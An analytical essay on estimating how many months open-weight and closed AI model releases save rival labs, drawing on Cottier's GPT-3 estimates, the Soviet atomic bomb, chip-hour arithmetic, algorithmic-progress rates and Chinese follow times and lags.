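OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private, so Cottier's six-month figure measures the effect of news and papers. An analyst should include that effect only when comparing a release with full secrecy, because rivals hear the same news when a company sells access to a model.

Not every release has a news effect this large. GPT-3 surprised at least some labs, which learned from it that spending far more on computation was worthwhile. An open-weight model that does what closed models have already done gives a well-funded rival little reason to change its plans.

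Cottier also made rougher guesses about other things that developers publish or withhold. Several concern GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI produced while trying to replicate GPT-3. The ranges are 90 percent intervals.

| What developers published or could have published | What it sped up, or would have | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's training settings | GPT-NeoX-20B | 1 month (0 to 3) |
| Code for training a model like GPT-3 | GPT-NeoX-20B | 2 months (1 to 6) |
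| Code for training a model like GPT-3 | Meta's OPT-175B | 2 weeks (1 to 6 weeks) |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them | GPT-NeoX-20B | 4 weeks (1 to 10 weeks) |
| Weights of OPT-175B and BLOOM | Progress in applying language models to particular tasks | Half a month (0 to 2 months) |

These estimates are rough. Cottier gives the time saved by the training settings as a month in his summary but two weeks in his detailed discussion. The difference between EleutherAI and Meta is more informative. He thinks the same code would have saved EleutherAI, a volunteer group most of whose members worked part-time, about four times as long as it would have saved Meta, a large company with more engineers and experience.

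Cottier thought that publishing weights openly probably had no significant effect on the development of more advanced models. The weights arrived two years after GPT-3, when Google and DeepMind already had better models. He expected limited access to computation and talent to hold back new models even if developers published weights much sooner. This is some evidence that open weights speed up leading labs only slightly. But Cottier was writing before DeepSeek-R1, whose outputs turned much smaller models into good reasoners, so his estimate of half a month is a poor guide to how much time a strong reasoning model would save a start-up today.

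The method carries over to a weight release. The analyst would plot the rival's own models up to the day before the release, extend that trend to the released model's level, and ask engineers who know the rival's labs when they would have expected them to reach it. If possible, the trend should measure capability rather than computation, because a rival can reach GPT-3's performance with less computation than OpenAI used. Cottier estimates that better use of training data alone later cut the cost about threefold.

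### The Soviet atomic bomb

Spies gave Soviet physicists much of what a release gives a rival lab, including a working bomb design and measurements the physicists had not been able to make. Estimates of how much time this saved are a useful comparison because historians have since seen many of the Soviet records.

*Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the staff of the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, covers four people with access to atomic secrets. The most damaging was Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The staff considered how much the information would have helped the United States, rather than the Soviet Union. They thought that if the United States had known early in the Second World War what the Soviet Union had learned by the end of 1945, the American project would probably have been at least 18 months further ahead.

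This approach is sensible when a rival's work is secret, but it assumes that the same information would save both countries the same amount of time. The staff were also writing at the height of the Cold War, to help the committee assess the damage, and they don't explain how they arrived at 18 months.

Later accounts give similar or vaguer figures. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reported that spies may have saved Soviet scientists about two years, "according to some estimates". According to the Carnegie Corporation (1995), the historian David Holloway, who interviewed many participants for his book *Stalin and the Bomb*, believes the secrets saved "months or even years". Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, wrote at the time that espionage had let his team skip many laborious phases of the work.

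Holloway explains some reasons for this uncertainty in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway’s Interview* (2018). The first Soviet bomb copied the American plutonium design, and Fuchs supplied facts about plutonium that Soviet physicists couldn't have measured because they had no samples. But Holloway thinks they could have built a bomb without the intelligence, only more slowly. According to The New York Review of Books, the bomb's designers also had to check everything themselves because they weren't sure Fuchs's description was reliable.

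A shortage of uranium also limited how much time the information could save. In 1945 the Soviet Union didn't know where it would get enough. A Soviet team found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in Germany, which Kurchatov reportedly said saved a year in building the first experimental reactor. Similarly, a published model does little for a lab that is waiting for chips.

News of the bomb also had an effect. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made a fairly small research project the state's highest priority. Even without spies, the Soviet Union would have learned that the bomb worked. By contrast, a secret British report explaining that a bomb was feasible reached Moscow in October 1941 and had no immediate effect, partly because the secret police chief, Beria, suspected a trap.

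The bomb also provides a rare test of an expert baseline. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1953 as the expected date of the first Soviet bomb, though it also mentioned 1950 as a possibility. The Soviet Union tested one on August 29, 1949, after the estimate was written. Fuchs wasn't arrested until 1950, so the CIA's forecast was close to one that assumed no help from him. An analyst who used it as T₀ would have concluded that espionage saved nearly four years, more than twice the committee's minimum. Much of the difference probably arose because the CIA underestimated Soviet physicists and engineers.

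Soviet planners made the opposite mistake. Kurchatov, who had the stolen information, first aimed to finish in 1947, which was two years too early, while the CIA's forecast was almost four years too late. Both had strong reasons to forecast accurately, yet their errors were as large as the effect historians are trying to measure. Outsiders know far more about Chinese AI labs than the CIA knew about Kurchatov's project, but estimating that a release saved a lab three months still requires a more accurate baseline than either of these forecasts.

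### Where trends and experts mislead

A trend usually includes the effects of earlier releases. Suppose, with invented figures, that a rival's best model gains 12 points a year on some test while other countries keep publishing weights, and would gain 9 without them. A new release scores 6 points above the rival's best model. On the trend, the rival would reach that level in six months. If it does, the estimated time saved is zero, even though the rival would have needed eight months without any of the releases. This is less of a problem for a decision about one more release, because the earlier releases belong in the baseline anyway, but it biases towards zero any estimate of what open weights as a whole have done for a rival.

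Experts can correct for this only if they know the rival well, and few people outside a lab do. Cottier had three informants for his estimate of DeepMind and Google, and he gave a wide interval. He acknowledges that none of them told him in detail what either company would have done without GPT-3. More informants would help most if they had worked at different labs, since people who have read the same papers and articles tend to make the same mistakes. They should all answer the same question, in months and with a range.

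Cottier held his interviews about two years after GPT-3 appeared, when it was well known that larger models worked. People who know how something turned out often forget how uncertain it once looked. An engineer who doubted in 2019 that a model like GPT-3 was worth the money might say in 2022 that somebody would soon have built one anyway. That would make the estimate of time saved too low. Forecasts written before the release avoid this problem, but they can still be badly wrong, as the CIA's was.

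Another lab may also have been about to make the same discovery. Cottier calls this multiple discovery in *Background for Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, and says that considering it helps to judge how much difference a publication made. OpenAI had published its paper on scaling laws, the main idea behind GPT-3, four months before GPT-3 itself, and some OpenAI staff worried that others would make the discovery first. But nobody announced a comparable model until the Korean company Naver did, a year after GPT-3. A year was more than enough time to start from nothing, since Meta later built and trained OPT-175B in only 78 days. Cottier concluded that another developer would have taken about six months to make the discovery if OpenAI had published neither paper, again with a range of 1 to 18 months. This isn't independent support for his other six-month figure, because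 he derived one from the other.

Labs sometimes keep finished models secret, so a year without announcements is weaker evidence than it seems. DeepMind published its Gopher paper a year after training the model. A lab that OpenAI had narrowly beaten might also have held back its result to improve it, although Cottier thinks the chance that this happened is less than 50 percent.

Physicists in two countries reached nearly the same result before the Soviet bomb project began. In 1940 Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, working in Britain, calculated that a bomb would need only kilograms of enriched uranium, not tons. Two Soviet physicists, starting from the same published paper by Peierls, independently arrived at 10 kilograms, but the German invasion interrupted them before they could publish. A spy then passed the British conclusion to Moscow. An analyst who had only the intelligence files would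 have credited espionage with a result that Soviet physicists already had. Still, the British report convinced Kurchatov that a bomb was more feasible than he had thought.

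## Converting saved computation and work into months

Analysts can estimate T₀ in one step from trends or expert opinion. An analyst who knows a particular lab well can instead list what the release spares the lab, work out how long each item would have taken, and count only the items that would have delayed the project.

### What holds a project up

A project's critical path is the chain of tasks that determines when it finishes. Only shortening a task on this path makes the project finish sooner. Suppose a lab plans to build a new model as follows (the figures are invented).

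| Task | Duration | Can start |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and installing new chips | 6 months | Now |
| Collecting and cleaning text | 5 months | Now |
| Testing designs on the old chips | 4 months | Now |
| Pre-training | 3 months | When all of the above are finished |
| Post-training | 3 months | After pre-training |

The lab will finish in month 12, because it has to wait six months for the chips and then train for six more.

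Now an American company publishes a model, and the lab copies its architecture and uses the model to filter text. The design tests take one month instead of four, and preparing the text takes three months instead of five. The release saves the lab five months of work, but the chips still arrive in month 6, so the lab still finishes in month 12 and the acceleration is zero.

If the lab starts from the published weights instead, it needs no new chips, text or pre-training. If it spends a month learning to work with the model and five months on post-training, which is slower on the old chips, it finishes in month 6, half a year earlier than it otherwise would. An analyst who added up the four tasks the lab skipped would get a saving of 18 months, which is longer than the whole project.

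The time saved also depends on when the model is released. If it came out in month 8, the lab would be two-thirds of the way through its own pre-training. Even on the new chips, a month of learning and three months of post-training would take the lab to month 12, so it would gain nothing by switching to the released model.

How much time a lab gains from saved staff work also depends on whether that work would have delayed its launch. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) say in *Llama 2* that Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version of Meta's model, took several months of research. A lab that adopts it saves those months if it would otherwise have had to do the research just before launching its own product. It saves much less if a separate team would have done the research while the rest of the lab waited for chips.

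### From chip-hours to days

Developers often report how many chip-hours a training run took, where one chip-hour is one chip running for an hour. Converting this into time takes one division:

days = chip-hours / (24 × number of chips)

Touvron and colleagues report that training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 took 1,720,320 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 gives 30.84 million GPU-hours on the newer H100 for the largest version. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) repeats Meta's figures for two later models, one of which, Maverick, is in the table.

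| Model | Chip | Chip-hours | Days on 1,000 chips | Days on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | A100 | 1.72 million | 72 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | H100 | 7.0 million | 292 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | H100 | 30.84 million | 1,285 | 128 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | H100 | 2.38 million | 99 | 10 |

Llama 2 70B saves a lab with 1,000 A100s more than two months of computation, and a lab with 10,000 a week. The larger lab might well spend longer than a week adapting the model. Llama 3.1 405B saves the smaller lab a run of three and a half years, which it would never have attempted. A saving that long means the lab would have reached the capability some other way, if at all.

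Other figures from Meta roughly confirm the chip-hours reported for Llama 3.1 405B. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta planned 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the model, and each chip performed about 400 trillion a second in the main configuration, which implies 26.4 million chip-hours. The model card's figure of 30.84 million is 17 percent higher, a plausible gap given that Meta also lists 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone. On 16,384 chips, the most Meta used, 30.84 million chip-hours is about 78 days.

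Reported chip-hours can also leave out time a lab has to spend. *Apertus* (2025), the report on a Swiss open model, puts the main run of its 70-billion-parameter version at about 6 million chip-hours, excluding failures and downtime. That would take 61 days on 4,096 chips, but the developers estimate about 90 days in practice, even with everything already set up.

### Experiments and replacement cost

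The final training run usually accounts for a small part of the computation a developer uses to create a model. *LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on the first Llama, estimates that the company used 2,048 A100s for about five months to develop the whole family of models. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) quotes Meta as saying that the largest model's final run took about 21 days on the same number of chips.

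Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared three companies over about a year each. Final runs made up 9.6 percent of research and development (R&D) computing costs at OpenAI, 22.6 percent at MiniMax and 12.3 percent at Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). They warn that these are shares of spending, and that experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs. Spending shares suit an estimate in months, because a chip sitting idle between experiments is still unavailable for other work.

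A lab that would otherwise have built an equivalent of Llama 2 70B itself therefore skips at least the 72 days of computation. Dividing the 72 days by the three companies' shares gives between 10 months and two years on 1,000 chips. This range is closer to an upper bound, because R&D budgets also pay for work on later models and a follower can skip some experiments by reading papers. The range also assumes that the lab uses the released weights and not just the design.

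The computation a release saves a rival is the amount the rival would otherwise need to reach the same capability. For an older release, this can be far less than even the developer's final training run used, because the rival can use the best methods of its own day. Epoch AI's *Llama 3.1-405B* shows that the model ranked third of 67 when Meta released it in July 2024 and now ranks 162nd of 240. If the computation needed for a given capability falls six-fold a year, a lab starting two years after the release would need a thirty-sixth of the 30.84 million chip-hours Meta used, or 36 days on 1,000 chips instead of 1,285.

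### When a lab can't yet afford the run

Dividing the chip-hours saved by the number of chips gives the time saved for a lab that has enough chips and only has to wait for the run to finish. Many labs can't spare enough computation to start the run, so they have to wait until they get more chips or until better methods reduce the computation needed. A release that lowers this requirement shortens that wait.

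Let g be the saving factor, so that g = 2 means the release halves the computation the lab needs. Let r be the factor by which the lab's effective compute (its training computation multiplied by the efficiency of its methods and data) would have grown in a year without the release. After t years it would have grown by rᵗ. The release spares the lab the time in which it would have grown by g, so rᵗ = g, and in months

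months saved = 12 × ln(g) / ln(r)

For g = 2 and r = 3 this is 12 × 0.693 / 1.099, or about 7.6 months.

| r | What could produce it | Two-fold saving | Four-fold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Fixed chips, methods improving 3x a year | 7.6 months | 15.1 months |
| 6 | Fixed chips, methods improving 6x a year | 4.6 months | 9.3 months |
| 10 | Fixed chips, methods improving 10x a year | 3.6 months | 7.2 months |
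| 15 | Computation growing 5x and methods improving 3x | 3.1 months | 6.1 months |
| 41 | Computation growing 4.1x and methods improving 10x | 2.2 months | 4.5 months |

The faster a lab would have progressed anyway, the fewer months a given reduction in computation or work saves it. A four-fold reduction saves only twice as many months as a two-fold one, because each doubling would have taken the lab the same amount of time.

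A lab that already had enough computing power for the full run gains much less from the same release. If it expected to train for 90 days and now needs half the computation, it can finish in 45 days, six weeks early, though it might prefer to keep training and get a better model. An analyst has to decide which case applies to the lab, because adding the six weeks to the 7.6 months would count the same saving twice.

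The right value of r depends on whether the lab's stock of chips is growing. If the stock is fixed, r is the rate at which the lab's methods would have improved. If it is growing, r is that rate multiplied by the growth in the lab's training computation. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites growth in training computation of 4.1x a year for notable models. That figure describes the whole field, and the training computation of a lab that has trouble buying chips may grow far more slowly. A forecast of 15x a year for effective compute would be reasonable for a well-funded American company but probably too high for a Chinese university.

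### How fast methods improve

Estimates of yearly progress in methods vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about 3x from the falling price of running open models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets 3.5x from the length of the tasks that models can complete. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines scores from many tests, has a central estimate of 6x, but its results for different model families range from 1x (no progress) to 50x.

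The most useful recent figure comes from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026. After reviewing the literature, Anson Ho puts progress at around 10x a year, including post-training, with an 80 percent interval from 2x to 50x. He adds that he might give a different answer on another day. Epoch AI's list of its work on the subject, *AI software progress*, showed no newer estimate in late November 2026.

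With Ho's best guess, a two-fold saving equals 3.6 months. At 2x a year it equals a year, and at 50x a year about two months, so even an analyst who knew g exactly would be uncertain about the number of months by a factor of about six.

Developers rarely disclose how much computation they used, so researchers have few models to study and especially little data on post-training. Some researchers also assume that all labs have equally good methods at any given time. Ho says this assumption could have led one of his own papers to overestimate the rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine.

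The rate also depends on which improvements it counts. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach finds only about 1.6x a year when he holds the data and model size fixed. Ho thinks better data has produced much of the progress that other studies measured, so a rate that excludes it is too low for a lab that can improve its data. It might suit a lab that has good engineers but can't get better text.

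For a lab trying to match an existing model, the relevant rate is how fast the minimum computation needed to match it falls. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates this rate by tracking models that reached a given capability level with less computation than any earlier model. A weighted average of its results is about 60x a year. At that rate, halving the computation needed saves only about two months. A commenter in the paper's forum discussion considers 60x an overestimate but 3x too low.

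Catch-up rates, like other trends, include the effects of earlier releases. Some of those record-setting models were probably trained on the outputs of stronger ones, and some may have started from published weights. This makes r too high and the gain too small when estimating the combined effect of all open releases.

The effect of an improvement can depend on how much computation a lab has. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design, the LSTM, at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶, according to Epoch AI's account. The paper argues that most measured progress between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grew with scale.

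If that is right, a lab with a fixed stock of chips improves more slowly than published rates imply, so its r is lower and each saving is worth more months. But it also gets a smaller g when it copies a design that works best at scale. The evidence is suggestive at most, because the researchers extrapolated to runs about 100,000 times larger than any they tested.

### Errors that inflate the estimate

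A lab can use a released model as a starting point or as a teacher, and an analyst can easily double-count by adding the savings from both. Suppose a lab's project needs 100 units of computation, 80 for pre-training and 20 for post-training. Starting from the released weights saves the 80 units of pre-training. Training its own model with the released one as a teacher would instead cut the total from 100 units to 25, a saving of 75, which fits the several-fold saving that Epoch AI thinks possible. Adding the two savings gives 155 units, which is more than the whole project needs.

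The mistake is harder to see in the formula. Starting from the released weights gives a five-fold saving, and multiplying it by the four-fold saving from using the model as a teacher gives 20. At r = 10, that converts to 15.6 months, compared with 8.4 for starting from the weights alone. But a model that starts from the released weights can already do what the released model can, so also using the released model as its teacher adds little.

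Ho also points out that distillation lowers the computation needed to reach levels that an existing model has already reached, but doesn't by itself take a lab beyond them. An analyst therefore shouldn't use a saving measured below that model's level to estimate how much sooner a rival will surpass it.

Estimates also often omit the time a lab needs to learn to use the release. If a two-fold saving is worth 4.6 months and learning takes two months, the lab gains 2.6 months. Subtracting a fixed amount hardly affects a large estimate but can reduce a small one to zero, which is another reason to expect little gain for labs with many chips.

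Treating the gain on one benchmark as a gain in general ability can cause the largest error. In Epoch AI's figures for distillation from R1, a five-fold saving is plausible for science questions, and the saving on mathematics is a hundredfold. At r = 10, these convert to 8.4 months and two years. The two-year figure would be right for a question about competition mathematics. For general capability, it is safer to use the saving at which the distilled model keeps its performance across a wide range of tests.

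### Whether chip scarcity makes a release worth more

A lab with half as many chips takes twice as long to finish the same run, so a release that lets it skip the run saves it twice as many days. If American export controls keep chips from Chinese labs, each chip-hour a release saves them should therefore save more days than it would for a lab with more chips.

Denain and Wu's spending figures give an idea of how much more. They assume that an hour on a chip costs between $1.50 and $3. At $2, each company's R&D computing budget buys the number of chip-hours shown in the table. The last column shows how long the company would need to match the 30.84 million chip-hours used to train Llama 3.1 405B if it spent the whole budget on training.

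| Company | Period | R&D computing costs | Chip-hours at $2 | Time to match Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 2.5 billion | 4.5 days |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 108 million | 104 days |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 71 million | 160 days |

No company would spend its whole budget this way, and the results depend on the assumed price. But avoiding the same run saves MiniMax about 35 times as much time as it saves OpenAI. Both Chinese companies are start-ups, so the figures exaggerate the gap between the two countries' largest firms.

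National figures are less reliable. Aberdeen Investments' *Who's winning the AI race?* gives American companies an estimated 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies 10 percent, but an asset manager's summary is weak evidence. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The share could be around 1 percent by 2028 if Huawei can't get foreign memory chips. These estimates measure production in China, but Chinese labs also use Nvidia chips. The same page reports trade data consistent with more than $3 billion worth of chips being smuggled through Malaysia.

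Export controls are only part of the reason for the gap. Kyle Chan told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese labs, especially start-ups, lack computing power because of both the controls and limited capital. Chan noted that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Even without the controls, each chip-hour saved would speed up Z.ai more than OpenAI.

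For a lab that is waiting until it has enough compute for a run, the months saved depend on how fast its effective compute grows, not on how much it has. Whether the gap between American and Chinese labs is growing therefore matters more than its size. Suppose methods improve 3x a year everywhere, while computation grows 4x a year at an American lab and 2x at a Chinese one. Then r is 12 for the American lab and 6 for the Chinese one, and halving the computation needed saves them 3.3 and 4.6 months respectively. If computation grew 4x a year at both, each would save 3.3 months, even if the Chinese lab had only a tenth of the chips. Epoch AI weakly guesses that the overall gap has not changed much so far, but gives reasons to think it will widen.

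Chinese chips also take up labs' staff time. Blablová and Rahman reported in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025) that developers often describe Huawei's software as unstable and poorly documented, with frequent crashes. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings* quotes a ByteDance advertisement that gives priority to engineers who have worked with Chinese chips. A release that lets a lab skip a training run on such chips also saves the time its engineers would have spent on it.

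A shortage of chips also limits what a lab can do with a release, because further training and reinforcement learning need chips too. Distillation may suit Chinese labs better than most other uses of a release. Blablová and Rahman found that many Chinese teams run finished models on Huawei chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Such a team could use Huawei chips to generate text with the released model, then use Nvidia chips to train its own model on that text. Generating the text would therefore use little of its Nvidia capacity, which is scarcer.

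## Reading follow times and lags without mistaking them for effects

An analyst using trends, expert opinion or chip-hours still has to guess what a lab would otherwise have done. Anyone can look up when Chinese labs matched particular American models, but these dates give only T₁, when the rival reached a capability, and not T₀, when it would have reached it without the release.

Analysts calculate both lags and follow times from the dates. A follow time runs from one model's release to the first comparable model from a rival.

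### How long Chinese labs took to match particular models

Most rows in the table below use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A Chinese model counts as comparable if it scored higher than the model it followed, or no more than about a point lower. Epoch AI allows the same margin when comparing the two countries.

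| Model followed | Weights | Comparable Chinese model | Follow time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Closed | PanGu-α, April 2021 (comparable in size only) | 11 months |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Closed | DeepSeek-V2, May 2024 | 14 months |
| Llama 2 70B, July 2023 | Open | Qwen-14B, September 2023 | 2 months at most |
| Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | Open | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 5 months at most |
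| o1-preview, September 2024 | Closed | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4 months |
| o3, April 2025 | Closed | DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 7.5 months |
| gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | Open | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | None, since R1 came first |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Closed | Qwen 3.6 Plus, April 2026 | 8 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, February 2026 | Closed | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 5 months |

The GPT-3 row is the weakest. Huawei's PanGu-α had 200 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but size is a poor guide to ability. According to Cottier, the first comparable model from another developer was Naver's, a year after GPT-3. The Kimi K3 row relies on a preliminary score of 155.5, which the blogger scaling01 calculated from early test results (*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, 2026).

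The o3 row shows how fragile such figures are. In Epoch AI's published scores with data to December 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about two points below o3, and no Chinese model had matched o3. When Epoch AI recalculated its scores in 2026 with more test results, the difference fell below one point, so V3.2 now counts as having matched o3 in December 2025. If an analyst requires a higher score, the first match is Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, and the follow time is more than nine months.

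### How analysts measure a lag

For each day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score so far and finds the last day on which the best American model was no more than a point ahead of it. The lag is the time between the two days. In mid-December 2025, for instance, the best Chinese score was 145.3, from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. OpenAI's o3 had passed that by more than a point on April 16, so the lag was eight months.

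A lag measured this way grows by one day each day until a Chinese lab releases a better model, and then it drops. The lag peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just as DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4. From 2023 to December 2025 it averaged seven months and never fell below four months.

The lag between open and closed models resembles the lag between China and the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are closed. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the open-model lag had averaged about three months since January 2023, with a 90 percent interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. That is less than half the average lag between the countries over nearly the same period. One reason is that Western models such as Llama count as open, and Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed model until September 2024. Epoch also counted an open model as caught up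 whenever the difference in scores was not statistically significant, which is often more lenient than a one-point limit.

Two government bodies run their own tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April 2026. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only cybersecurity and is the source of the figures Commey cites. UK AISI's broader *Frontier AI Trends Report* uses other people's data and gives a lag of four to eight months for open models in general.

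| Source | Comparison | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Best open and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | 8 months |
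| UK AISI | Open and closed models on cyber tasks | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on cyber tasks | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on an estimated ECI | July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

### How eight points can mean four months or nearly seven

From January to May 2026, the best open models scored eight ECI points below the best closed ones on average. According to Epoch AI, the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points take

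12 × 8 / 14 ≈ 6.9 months

Yet Epoch AI reports an average lag of four months for the same period. The difference comes mostly from how Epoch decides that an open model has caught up. Epoch recalculates every score many times from random samples of the test results, and counts an open model as having caught up if it beats an earlier closed one in at least 5 percent of these recalculations. When Epoch instead requires the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag rises to six months.

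On May 28, 2026, the last day Epoch analyzed, Kimi K2.6 had the best open score, 151.6, and GPT-5.5 Pro had the best closed score, 159.4. The difference equals 6.6 months of progress on the trend. The first closed model to score above 151.6 was Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, so the stricter rule gives a lag of just over six months. But Kimi K2.6's score is uncertain, ranging from 148.4 to 159.3, so the lenient rule can treat it as level with later closed models that scored a few points higher.

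The lenient rule finds the most recent closed model that the open one might equal, so noisier scores give a shorter lag even if the models are no closer in ability. The stricter rule is usually better for estimating when a rival reached a capability.

### Tests, private questions and unreleased models

Estimates of DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag depend heavily on who tested it. According to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*, DeepSeek presented the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were at most three months old. CAISI placed it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI found that V4 Pro trailed most in abstract reasoning, cybersecurity and software development, but nearly matched the best American models in mathematics.

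Private tests probably account for part of the difference. Epoch AI says open models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are secret, plausibly because their developers tune them more for public ones. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political agenda, but CAISI's figure of eight months is close to the lag on Epoch's mostly public tests, since Chinese models reached GPT-5's level on the ECI that same April.

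Estimates of Kimi K3's lag vary even more. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that before the release, American policymakers had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-twelve-month gap. The headline of the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the new gap at a couple of weeks. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed six months and thought it was at least four.

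Much of this comes from the choice of tests. The Artificial Analysis index, on which K3 was less than two months behind, gives 58 percent of its weight to short programming problems and to tasks that a model carries out using software tools, as an agent. scaling01 considers it a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers the ECI for general ability. Neither index is a good measure of skill at cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested that skill and found K3 far below the leading American models, but gave no lag in months.

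Differences in scores don't convert directly into time. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) cites a 2.7 percent gap between the best US and Chinese models, taken from Stanford University's AI Index. That gap could equal a few weeks or most of a year, depending on how fast scores on that measure rise.

Companies also keep some of their best models private. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Epoch AI warns that unreleased models may make the true gap larger than its figures show. A private model that is better than the public ones always widens the gap in points, but it lengthens the lag in months only if it reached the rival's present level before any public model did. scaling01's estimates put Mythos at about 161, well above K3's 155.5, so counting it doesn't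 change how long ago American models passed K3's level.

Mythos matters much more to when China will catch up. scaling01 extends the trend of Chinese scores and estimates that a Chinese model will reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos. That forecast puts Mythos's follow time at twice K3's lag of about five months. The lag measures how long ago the leaders were where the rival is now, so it can be much shorter than a follow time if the leaders have recently jumped ahead.

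### Whether Chinese labs now follow faster

Since 2024, Chinese labs have matched leading American models in four to nine months, compared with 14 months for GPT-4. But the follow times haven't kept shrinking. They took about four months to match o1-preview, roughly eight for o3 and GPT-5, and perhaps five for GPT-5.3 Codex.

The lags show no clear trend either. UK AISI found a narrowing gap on cyber tasks, while CAISI's report shows a widening one across a broader set of tests. The Decoder notes that the gap on the Artificial Analysis index has stayed fairly steady. Epoch's average lag for open models rose from three months to four, but Epoch changed its method between the two estimates, and the interval around the earlier one easily includes four months.

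A lag that stays the same in months can still mean a growing gap in ability if progress speeds up. At six ECI points a year, the pace Epoch gives for models without reasoning, a four-month lag is a gap of two points. At 14 points a year, the same lag is a gap of almost five.

Chinese labs were unusually fast to copy the method behind OpenAI's reasoning models, but they took longer to match OpenAI's best results with it. OpenAI released o1-preview on September 12, 2024. Alibaba released a preview of its own reasoning model, QwQ-32B, 11 weeks later, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 scored about 139 on the ECI, above o1-preview but three points below the full o1, which OpenAI had released in December. DeepSeek didn't come within a point of o1 until an update in May 2025, over five months after o1's release, and OpenAI had already released o3 by then.

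The method was probably quick to copy because a lab that already had a strong base model, as DeepSeek did, needed little additional computation to apply it. To match GPT-4, Chinese labs had to obtain far more chips or find much more efficient methods. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-4, six times as many as DeepSeek used for V3 more than a year later. Extrapolating from the four months between o1-preview and R1 would therefore underestimate the follow time for a model whose advantage comes from a much larger training run.

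### Why quick imitation doesn't implicate open weights

The six closed models in the table have an average follow time of about eight months. Among the open models, Chinese labs matched Llama 2 within about two months and Llama 3.1 405B within five, and they were already level with gpt-oss-120b when it came out. This difference doesn't by itself show that open weights cut the follow time by more than half.

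But the open models were mostly easier to match, whether or not anyone used their weights. Llama 2 scored 13 points below GPT-4, which was already four months old. Llama 3.1 405B matched the best closed models, but GPT-4o had scored almost the same two months earlier. DeepSeek reached that level more than seven months after GPT-4o, a gap close to the average for closed models.

The timing of Qwen-14B also suggests that Llama 2 was not the main cause. Alibaba published it ten weeks after Llama 2, which is a short time to plan a model, train it on up to 3 trillion tokens and test it, so the project was most likely well under way when Llama 2 came out in July.

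Chinese labs followed o1-preview faster than any other model that led the field at release, although OpenAI never published its weights. A short follow time is therefore not evidence by itself that open weights sped up the followers. The case also doesn't prove that open weights are unimportant, since earlier open releases may partly explain why DeepSeek was ready to move so fast.

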